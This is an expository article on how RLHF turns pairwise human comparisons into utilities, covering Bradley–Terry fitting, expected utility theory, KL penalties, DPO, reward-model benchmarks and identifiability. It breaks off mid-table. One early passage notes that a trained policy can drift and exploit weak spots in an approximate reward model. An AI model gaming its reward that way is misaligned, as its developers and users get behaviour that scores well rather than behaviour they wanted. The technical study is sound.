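# Learning utilities from pairwise human comparisons, and the distortions this brings to reinforcement learning from human feedback

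## How human comparisons become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that score highly on a reward function, a formula that gives every action a number. For many tasks nobody can write that formula, so RLHF uses a model of human choices instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from qualitative feedback, such as which of two behaviours a person prefers. Researchers applied the approach to Atari games in 2017 and to language models from 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

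In economics, a utility is a number that expresses how much a person values an outcome. RLHF estimates something like a utility from choices, usually pooled from many people, and optimises it. There are several kinds of utility, and whether averaging them is meaningful depends on which kind the comparisons supply.

### From two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

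One pairwise comparison consists of the prompt, the two texts and the user's choice, and RLHF learns from nothing else. The comparison doesn't include the reason for the choice. The user may have known that Zuma had left office, liked the caveat, or just liked a fuller reply. It also doesn't include how much better the preferred answer was.

Before collecting comparisons, developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on sample answers so that it responds to questions. The resulting model will serve as the reference policy. "Policy" here means the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

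To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the fitted score. They adjust this network until the outputs people chose tend to score above the outputs people rejected. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the log-odds of choosing one output over another equal the first output's score minus the second's. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer scores 0, the model puts the log-odds of choosing the Ramaphosa answer at 1.5.

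In the last step the policy produces answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this can go badly. The reward model is only an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the approximation's weak spots. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the objective becomes:

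average score − λ × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy moves away. The KL weight λ sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

Suppose only the two South Africa answers are possible, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Its average score is 0.75. A policy that names Ramaphosa 70% of the time averages 1.05 at a KL of 0.08, and one that names him 99% of the time averages about 1.49 at a KL of 0.64. With λ at 1, subtracting the KL penalty leaves 0.97 for the 70% policy and 0.85 for the 99% policy, so the 70% policy is better. With λ at 0.1, the 99% policy is better, by 1.42 to 1.04. An exact formula gives the best policy for any λ. This calculation assumes that the scores are the kind of number that can be averaged.

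Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training process others followed, was trained with roughly 10,000 sample answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Later developers often skipped the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it solves the same optimisation problem, so the same doubts about the reward numbers apply.

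### Why people compare

Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert gives this as a main reason for collecting preferences, as do Liu and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

All of this favours judging over demonstrating, but it supports ratings as much as comparisons, since a mark out of five is also a judgement. Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because raters use the scale differently. A strict rater might give the two South Africa answers a 1 and a 3, while a generous rater gives them a 3 and a 5. A fit that took the marks literally would treat the strict rater's better answer and the generous rater's worse one as equals, even though both raters agree on which answer is better. In a comparison,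 one person judges both texts at the same time, so that person's own standard cancels out.

A comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be poor. Screen layout can also sway a choice, a labeller's taste can shift over a long run of examples, and choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

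According to Lambert, developers mostly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data. Many ask labellers for more than which answer they prefer. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but reduced each judgement to a win or loss before fitting the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference.

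### Comparisons beside automatic checks in 2026

If a maths problem has a known answer, or a piece of code comes with tests, a short program can return 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert says most current innovation is in this area. RLHF dominated discussion of this late stage of training in early 2023, but is now one of several parts of it.

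Some developers don't use RLHF. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous programmatic check, so the team didn't have to train a reward model, whose noise might have outweighed the signal. Lambert notes that developers can often drop the KL penalty too in long training runs on checkable problems, because the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but acknowledges that this is mostly difficult for open-ended helpfulness.

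The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) still relies on comparisons in its RLHF stage, which is separate from its stages for reasoning and coding. The RLHF stage uses prompts from an older public dataset, scores from an openly available Bradley–Terry reward model, and no new human labels. The team designed its reward differently because the scores are unbounded and noisy, and a higher score does not always mean a better response. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) instead combined the two kinds of training, mixing maths prompts with chat prompts and scoring both with one reward model trained on preference data. The policy kept its gains in maths and added most of the gains on open-ended prompts.

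*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric-based reward in which a judge model marks each criterion on a list as met or unmet, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Whoever sets the weights decides directly how much each criterion counts, whereas RLHF estimates this from human choices.

Language models now also make many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent, and regards the human data as noisier but less biased. How the leading developers mix the two is not public. Comparisons clearly seem to still be used for questions without right answers, such as those about tone, tact, or which of two poems is better. People probably disagree more about these than about arithmetic.

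### Kinds of utility

A user ranks three possible replies to the South Africa question from best to worst: the right name, "I'm not sure", and the wrong name.

**Ordinal** utility records only the order of the options. The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same ranking, so the gap of 98 in the second set has no meaning.

With **cardinal** utility, ratios of differences are meaningful. If the right name has utility 1, "I'm not sure" has 0.4 and the wrong name has 0, then going from "I'm not sure" to the right name gains 0.6, which is 1.5 times the 0.4 gained by going from the wrong name to "I'm not sure". Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but if today's rise was twice yesterday's on one scale, it was also twice yesterday's on the other. Claims about such ratios need evidence beyond the ranking. That evidence could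 come from how strong people say their preferences are, how consistently they choose, or how they treat risk, and these sources may give different ratios.

We infer **von Neumann–Morgenstern** utilities from choices under risk. For example, we can ask a user how often a model that always guesses must name the right president for its guesses to be exactly as good as "I'm not sure". If the user says 40% of the time, "I'm not sure" gets a utility of 0.4, on a scale where the right name is 1 and the wrong name is 0. Bonanno's game theory textbook (2015) uses the same procedure to find the utility of an outcome ranked between the best and the worst.

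John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. First, the person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings contain no cycles. Second, between two gambles on the best and worst outcomes, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. Third, every outcome in between is exactly as good to the person as some gamble on the best and worst. Fourth, replacing an outcome inside a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as before. Under these conditions, one can replace each intermediate outcome in a gamble with its equivalent mix of best and worst, which reduces the gamble to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

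Real people violate these conditions. In a 1952 survey by the economist Maurice Allais, most respondents preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $5 million, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be below 89/90, while the second requires it to be above 89/90. Bonanno concludes that the theory is better read as advice for rational choosers than as a description of how people actually choose.

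Expected utility theory still applies to RLHF because a policy is a gamble over the outputs it might produce for each prompt. Ranking policies by average score matches a person's ranking only if the scores behave like that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive constant and adds another constant, leaving ratios of differences unchanged. Here, a nonaffine transformation means one that keeps the order but changes those ratios. The table applies one transformation of each kind to the utilities of the three replies. It also includes a model that guesses and is right half the time.

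| | Original | Times 10, plus 5 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.4 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Wrong name | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Guess, right half the time (average) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

Guessing beats "I'm not sure" on the original and affine scales but loses under the square root. The square-root column describes a different, more cautious user who ranks the three replies in the same order. If both users always chose the reply they valued more, they would make the same pairwise choices among the three.

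**Interpersonally comparable** utility adds the premise that one person's unit is worth the same as another's. Suppose Ana wants short replies and Ben wants long ones. If each person's preferred length has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, short and long replies tie on total utility. Multiplying Ben's utilities by three is a positive affine transformation, so it leaves his preferences unchanged, but long replies then have a total of 3 and short replies a total of 1. Ana's and Ben's individual choices cannot settle which scaling is right. If the totals are meant to measure welfare, putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

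### What the comparisons have to support

Error-free comparisons would reveal only the order of people's preferences. RLHF can also estimate how far apart the options are because people are inconsistent. If labellers pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model places C much further below A than B is. The resulting numbers look cardinal, but their spacing depends on an assumption about how people err. Labellers also haven't been asked to choose between gambles, and nothing in the method makes one person's units comparable with another's.

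Later uses of the scores have stricter requirements. Optimising an average score requires von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. With a KL penalty, the size of the unit also matters, because the penalty trades score against movement away from the reference model at a fixed rate. Averaging across people requires comparable units. Bargaining can often do without a common unit, but it requires each party's attitude to gambles and its utility at the disagreement point, which is what it gets if talks fail. It remains an open question how far scores fitted to comparisons can meet these requirements, and how any shortfall affects the trained model and the people it serves.

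## Fitting a utility to pairwise choices

Converting the Bradley–Terry model's log-odds into the probability that a person chooses output A over output B gives

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and s is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75% and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. The S-shaped curve σ, called the logistic function, is the model's link function. The usual justification for this particular curve is an account of how people make mistakes.

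### From errors to probabilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave such an account in 1927. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe the set-up. Each item has a true strength, the person perceives that strength plus a random error, and the item with the higher perceived strength wins. If we read strength as utility u and write ε for the error, the person chooses A when

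u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B)

or equivalently when ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference between two errors falls below the gap in utility. Whoever picks the distribution of the errors also picks the link function.

Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors. If each error has standard deviation SD, the difference between two independent errors is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √2 × SD. So P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × SD)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

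The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel errors, which have a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a standard Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write π(A) for e^u(A). The probability that A's perceived utility falls below x is then exp(−π(A)e^(−x)), and the same holds for B. For A to win with a perceived utility of x, A's value must land at x and B's must fall below it. Multiplying the density of A's value by the probability for B gives

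π(A) e^(−x) exp(−(π(A) + π(B)) e^(−x))

and adding this up over every possible x leaves π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Dividing top and bottom by π(A) turns this into σ(u(A) − u(B)). If the errors are only 1/β times as large, the gap in utility counts β times as much. This β is the choice sharpness, and the fitted score estimates β times the utility.

Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument for why errors would follow a Gumbel distribution, which treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The sensation's distribution approaches a Gaussian if the sensation is the average of the stimuli, but for many common kinds of stimulus it approaches a Gumbel if the sensation is the largest of them. Neither version obviously applies to someone comparing two answers about the president of South Africa.

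Whether the curve is logistic or Gaussian seldom matters much for predicting choices. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and the Gaussian curve predicts 91%. Hamilton and colleagues say that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study with much the same conclusion. However, the models agree on probabilities, and RLHF goes on to use the scores themselves.

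Other derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula don't assume errors. The psychologist Duncan Luce assumed in 1959 that removing options from a menu doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the remaining ones, which leads to the same formula. The formula also follows from assuming that odds multiply, so that if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 9 to 1. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

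### The likelihood and a worked fit

To fit the scores, we look for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Write w(i, j) for the number of times people chose i over j. The log-likelihood is

sum over all i and j of w(i, j) × log σ(s(i) − s(j))

The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). Collecting the terms that contain A's score, we find that a small increase in that score changes the log-likelihood at the rate

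A's observed wins − A's predicted wins

An item's predicted wins are the sum of the model's probabilities that it wins, over every comparison that included it. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each item's score is zero, so each item's predicted wins equal its observed wins. The log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is a global one, and any scores that make predicted and observed wins equal for every item are a best fit.

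Suppose people compare three outputs, A, B and C, 100 times per pair. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times, and A beats C 90 times. With scores of 0 for C, 1.10 for B and 2.20 for A, the model predicts exactly these counts.

Suppose instead that A beats C only 75 times. A then has 150 wins, B has 100 and C has 50. By symmetry, the utility gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If each gap is d, A's predicted wins are 100σ(d) + 100σ(2d), which equals 150 when d is about 0.76. The model then predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% of the time, and A beats C 82% of the time. These predictions match all three win totals, but the observed rate for every pair is 75%.

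People who know the right order but choose wrongly a quarter of the time, however large the gap in utility, would produce this record. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rarer as the gap grows, so it can't represent these people. If the model were true, fewer than one in a hundred records of 300 choices would fit it this badly, which is good grounds to reject it. RLHF datasets seldom permit this test because they usually contain only one judgement of each pair.

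With 100 comparisons per pair, the win totals are all that the fit uses. Very different records can therefore produce the same scores:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Gap between neighbours | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 90 | 1.10 | 75, 75, 90 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 0.76 | 68, 68, 82 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.76 | 68, 68, 82 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.76 | 68, 68, 82 |

In the bottom row, people always choose A over B and B over C, but choose A over C only half the time. The fitted model nevertheless treats A against C as the most predictable of the three comparisons. Because the fit depends only on the totals, it also works like a method of counting votes, which matters when the choices come from people who disagree.

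For a small set of items, statisticians still use Zermelo's method. It starts with every π equal to 1, then repeatedly replaces each item's π with its wins divided by the sum, over its comparisons, of 1 / (its own π + its opponent's π). For the record that fits exactly, one round gives A, B and C the values 1.65, 1 and 0.35, and further rounds approach the true ratios of 9 to 3 to 1. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, note that if a finite best fit exists, the method reaches it from any starting point, but can be slow. They also analyse a newer variant that is often much faster. It updates the items one at a time, and can fail to converge if they all change at once.

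### When no finite fit exists

Suppose A beats B in all 100 comparisons. A utility gap of 4.6 gives A a 99% chance of winning each comparison, and a gap of 6.9 gives it a 99.9% chance. A larger gap always makes 100 wins out of 100 more probable, so the best fit would put A's utility infinitely far above B's.

The same thing can happen with groups of items. If no item in a group ever loses to an item outside it, raising all the group's scores by the same amount leaves predictions within the group unchanged and improves predictions against outsiders. We can always raise them further, so no finite scores fit best. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite best fit exists, and is unique once we fix the zero, if and only if in every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022)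 restates this condition as a graph. If we draw an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the items through comparisons isn't enough to keep the estimates finite. The outcomes also have to run in both directions. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the comparisons link all three outputs, but nothing limits how high A's estimated utility rises or how low C's falls. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) connects this to a known problem in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When some combination of the inputs predicts every outcome perfectly, the estimates grow without limit and the fitted probabilities approach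 0 or 1.

RLHF data almost always violate Ford's condition. A typical prompt comes with two outputs and one judgement, so one output has won its only comparison. If each output had its own free score, the Ramaphosa answer's score would be infinitely far above the Zuma answer's because of one user's click. Reward models avoid this because they don't give each output a free score.

### Sharing information across prompts

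A reward model converts the prompt and output together into a list of numbers called features. For the language model LLaMA 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Liu and colleagues observe that if we hold the features fixed, fitting the weights becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the chosen output's features and the rejected output's.

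A simple model might score answers on just two features: whether the answer names the right person, and whether it adds a caveat. Across various prompts, people choose a right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time when neither has a caveat. Between two right answers, they choose the one with a caveat 60% of the time. The fitted weights are 2.20 for being right and 0.41 for the caveat. On a prompt that no labeller has seen, the model predicts that people will choose a right answer with a caveat over a wrong answer without one 93% of the time.

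When the utility is a weighted sum of features, the best fit matches predicted wins to observed wins for each feature instead of for each output. Outputs with a caveat beat outputs without one as often, in total, as the model predicts, but the predictions for individual prompts may be far off. If people like caveats about politicians and dislike them in arithmetic, a model with only these two features will apply a compromise to both. A real network adjusts both the features and the weights during training, so it can learn to separate the cases, but only if the data contain enough of both.

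For each comparison, training minimises the loss −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.20 when the chosen output leads by 1.5, and 1.70 when it trails by 1.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the size of each adjustment depends on 1 − σ(gap), which approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the chosen output. This weight is 0.50, 0.18 and 0.82 in the three cases above. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks differently from the labeller, some of which the labeller will have judged carelessly.

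A large network can still run into the problem of infinite scores. If it learns to order every training pair correctly, doubling its final weights lowers the loss further, and so does doubling them again. Lambert says that developers usually show a reward model each comparison only once to avoid overfitting, in which the network memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new cases. Stopping after one pass also keeps the scores finite, but their spread then probably depends partly on how long and how fast the network was trained, and not only on how consistently people chose.

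### The policy as its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same likelihood without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual KL-penalised objective. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective is

best policy(output) = reference policy(output) × e^(r / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

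r = λ × log(best policy / reference policy) + λ × log Z

Calculating Z would mean adding up over every possible output, which is hopeless for text. But Z is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a score that we can calculate from the policy itself:

DPO score = λ × log(policy / reference policy)

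DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy to make the comparisons as probable as possible. In the South Africa example, suppose λ is 1 and the reference policy gives each of the two answers half the time. If the policy being trained names Ramaphosa 82% of the time, the answers' DPO scores differ by log(0.82/0.5) − log(0.18/0.5), or about 1.5. The reward model in the earlier example gave them the same gap, and naming Ramaphosa 82% of the time is the best policy for that reward.

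Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form of score can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the DPO scores rank wrongly. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

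DPO also has the problem of infinite scores. If one output always wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the policy's probability of the losing output falls towards zero. No positive λ prevents this, because λ only converts the policy's log-probabilities into scores.

Although the two methods share a likelihood, they can generalise differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The ordinary reward models were more robust when tested on paraphrased or translated responses. Their scores pass through the network's internal features, where a sentence and its paraphrase tend to lie close together. A DPO score depends on the probability of the exact words, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.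 When the researchers moved from general chat to mathematics and code, the DPO-style models did as well or better.

They also tested a rival explanation, that DPO does worse because the same model has to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The test task was to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start, which is much easier than finding one. The DPO-style model identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but produced no valid routes itself. Having to generate answers therefore doesn't seem to explain why DPO does worse.

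### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, meaning the share of pairs in which the chosen output gets the higher score. This accuracy depends heavily on the pairs. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the openly available model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 93.7% on the widely used test set RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench, which measures sensitivity to subtle differences in content, and 73.4% on JudgeBench. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), an older model in the same series scores 93.8% on RewardBench and 56.6% on another test set, PPE-P. That paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have leaked into training data.

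Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Each test item has four answers in different styles and prompts that each call for one of them, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%, but it picked the right answer out of all four only 49% of the time (chance is 25%). When the researchers reworded a prompt twice without changing its meaning, the model kept the same ranking of the four answers in 58% of cases. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 reached 62.7% on pairs, while a DPO policy built on the same model reached 55.4%, which fits the findings about paraphrases. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so these figures measure agreement with a designed task more than with human choices.

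*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that three of its models agree with people 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of the time on an internal held-out set. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with themselves and with one another. In the worked example where every pair splits 75 to 25, a model with the right order gets 75% accuracy, the highest any set of scores can reach.

The fitted scores in that example reach the maximum accuracy even though they predict the wrong probability for every pair. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, so scores of 0, 0.01 and 50 would be just as accurate. Held-out log-likelihood is more informative because it also penalises wrong probabilities.

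Order alone is not enough for training a policy either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Training can be faster with a less accurate model that separates those outputs more clearly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark scores were only weakly linked to policy quality in practice. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Starting the reward model and the policy from different base models hurt the policy more than a mediocre benchmark score did.

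*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring spacing separately from accuracy, by taking many pairs of items and correlating the size of the true difference in utility with the size of the fitted difference. A correlation of 1 means that the fit has recovered the relative distances, and 0 means that it has learned nothing about them, however accurate it is. The researchers could calculate this exactly on synthetic data, where they had chosen the utilities themselves, but nobody knows the true utilities behind human comparisons.

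## What the comparisons leave undetermined

More comparisons make the fitted scores more precise, but some features of the underlying utility would stay unknown even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this idea to human choices, calling a model of choice identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons that follow the model would be enough to infer a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Pairwise comparisons don't identify the zero or the unit of a person's utility, and RLHF gets the spacing between outputs from an assumed link function.

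### Scores on different prompts share no zero

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. In the South Africa example, the two answers scored 1.5 and 0, but scores of 11.5 and 10 would predict the same choices. Labellers never compare answers to different prompts, so we can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. Liu and colleagues say that developers therefore either impose a normalisation or read the scores only as relative comparisons. A normalisation picks one of the equivalent sets of scores and adds no information about people.

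A reward model still gives every output a definite number. It might give 1.5 to the Ramaphosa answer and 3 to a wrong answer to a sum, but no labeller has said the wrong answer is better. The part of a score that depends only on the prompt is probably a by-product of the network's initial weights and how it generalises.

This doesn't affect policy training, because adding a constant to the scores of all outputs for a prompt doesn't change which outputs are better or by how much. But it makes comparing scores across prompts unreliable. A developer who discards every training answer that scores below 1 may throw away good answers to some prompts and keep bad answers to others. A system that declines to answer when its best answer scores low has the same problem.

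Labellers could provide a zero point for each prompt's utilities by also comparing outputs with "no answer", which would place that option on the same scale as the other outputs for that prompt. But setting "no answer" to zero on every prompt would assume that failing to answer is always equally bad, and it is probably worse for a question about first aid than for a request for a joke.

### The unit is the person's own noise

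The fitted score estimates the utility times the choice sharpness β, and the comparisons determine only this product. A utility gap of 1 with a β of 2 gives the better output an 88% chance of being picked, and so does a gap of 2 with a β of 1. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods use a single fixed β to describe how noisy the feedback is overall. If we set β to 1, one unit of utility is the gap at which the person picks the better output 73% of the time.

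Suppose one labeller chooses A over B 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Their fitted utility gaps between A and B are 2.20 and 0.41. The first labeller may care more about the difference, or may read more carefully.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a separate β for each crowdworker and one set of utilities that all the workers share. Its β runs from −1 to 1 and is negative for a worker who tends to choose the worse item. If the two labellers share the same utilities, we can use this model to find that the first labeller's β is 5.4 times the second's. If their utilities may differ, each labeller's comparisons again give only the product of β and the utilities. Even with shared utilities, reversing the sign of every β and every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we also have to assume that most workers tend to choose the better item.

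Sharpness can also vary between prompts. If people judge poems less consistently than arithmetic answers, the same utility gap produces a smaller score gap for poems, so the scores understate how much people care about the difference between two poems.

### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

Take the two users from the first section, who rank the three replies in the same order but space them differently. Without mistakes, their choices are identical. If both make mistakes according to the logistic curve, with a β of 2, their choices differ:

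| | Right name over "I'm not sure" | "I'm not sure" over wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original user (1, 0.4, 0) | 77% | 69% |
| Cautious user (1, 0.63, 0) | 68% | 78% |

The original user's log-odds are 1.2 and 0.8, so the ratio of that user's utility gaps is 1.5. This ratio can be recovered because a noisy chooser's error rate depends on the size of the gap. A perfect chooser would pick the better reply every time, whatever the size of the gap. Too much noise also destroys the information, since at a β of 0 every choice is a coin flip.

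Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove theorems about this. They study tasks in which a system takes a sequence of steps and earns a reward at each one. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. In the table, "noisy" means that errors follow the logistic curve with a known β, which the literature calls Boltzmann noise.

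| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data fix | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of behaviour, including an empty one | The reward of every possible step | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Differences in return | A constant added to every return |
| Noiseless comparisons of any pieces | The order of the pieces | The unit, and in some tasks the spacing |
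| Noiseless comparisons of complete sequences | The order of the sequences | The constant and the unit, and in some tasks more |
| Choices between lotteries over complete sequences | Ratios of differences in return | The constant and the unit |

The top row holds because the empty piece has a return of 0 by definition. The log-odds of choosing a single step over it are therefore β times that step's reward, and dividing by β gives the reward. Ordinary RLHF has neither an empty piece to fix the zero of the reward scale nor a known β to fix its unit.

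RLHF is closer to the second row, because labellers compare complete outputs for one prompt. Without a known β, those comparisons leave both the constant and the unit undetermined, just as lottery choices do. If the logistic model were exactly right, pairwise comparisons would therefore be as informative as choices between gambles. This equivalence depends on the strong assumption that the same return function governs both a person's mistakes and their attitude to risk. A labeller might, 99% of the time, choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, because the mistake is easy to see. The same labeller might accept almost any risk of a spelling mistake to avoid a small risk of a factual error. Their error rate would then reflect how easy the difference is to notice more than how much it matters.

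Noiseless comparisons can also fix the spacing in tasks where rewards add up. In one example, action X earns 1 and action Y earns 1 plus the discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.9, doing X twice earns 1 + 0.9, the same as doing Y once. A perfect judge is therefore indifferent between the two, which fixes Y's reward at 1.9 times X's. In another example, only one step earns anything, and perfect comparisons establish only that its reward is positive. Labellers who judge whole texts have no such sums to compare, so even perfect choices would reveal only how they rank the texts.

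Skalse and colleagues call data sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result. By this test, noisy comparisons are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Noiseless comparisons can be insufficient when outcomes depend on chance, because reward functions that rank outcomes the same way can favour different gambles.

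Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that imperfect choice has a similar advantage when people demonstrate a task instead of comparing outputs. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias in small random decision problems, then inferred the rewards while knowing the bias. For seven of the eight, including Boltzmann noise, some strength of the bias led to better inference than perfect rationality. They also proved that Boltzmann noise can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect choice.

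All these gains require knowing how people err. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data. If error rates don't depend on the gap in utility between two options, as when every pair splits 75 to 25, the choices contain no information about the spacing of utilities. If error rates do depend on the gap, the spacing we infer depends on the link function we assume.

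### The same choices with different spacings

Suppose people choose B over C in 75% of comparisons and A over B in 99%. We apply the inverse of the link function to each percentage to get the gap in utility. Each link gives utilities in its own unit, so we then rescale them to put C at 0 and A at 1. The table adds a third link, which assumes that errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a distribution in which very large errors are fairly common.

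| Link | Gap between B and C | Gap between A and B | B's utility after rescaling | Predicted wins for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 4.60 | 0.193 | 99.66% |
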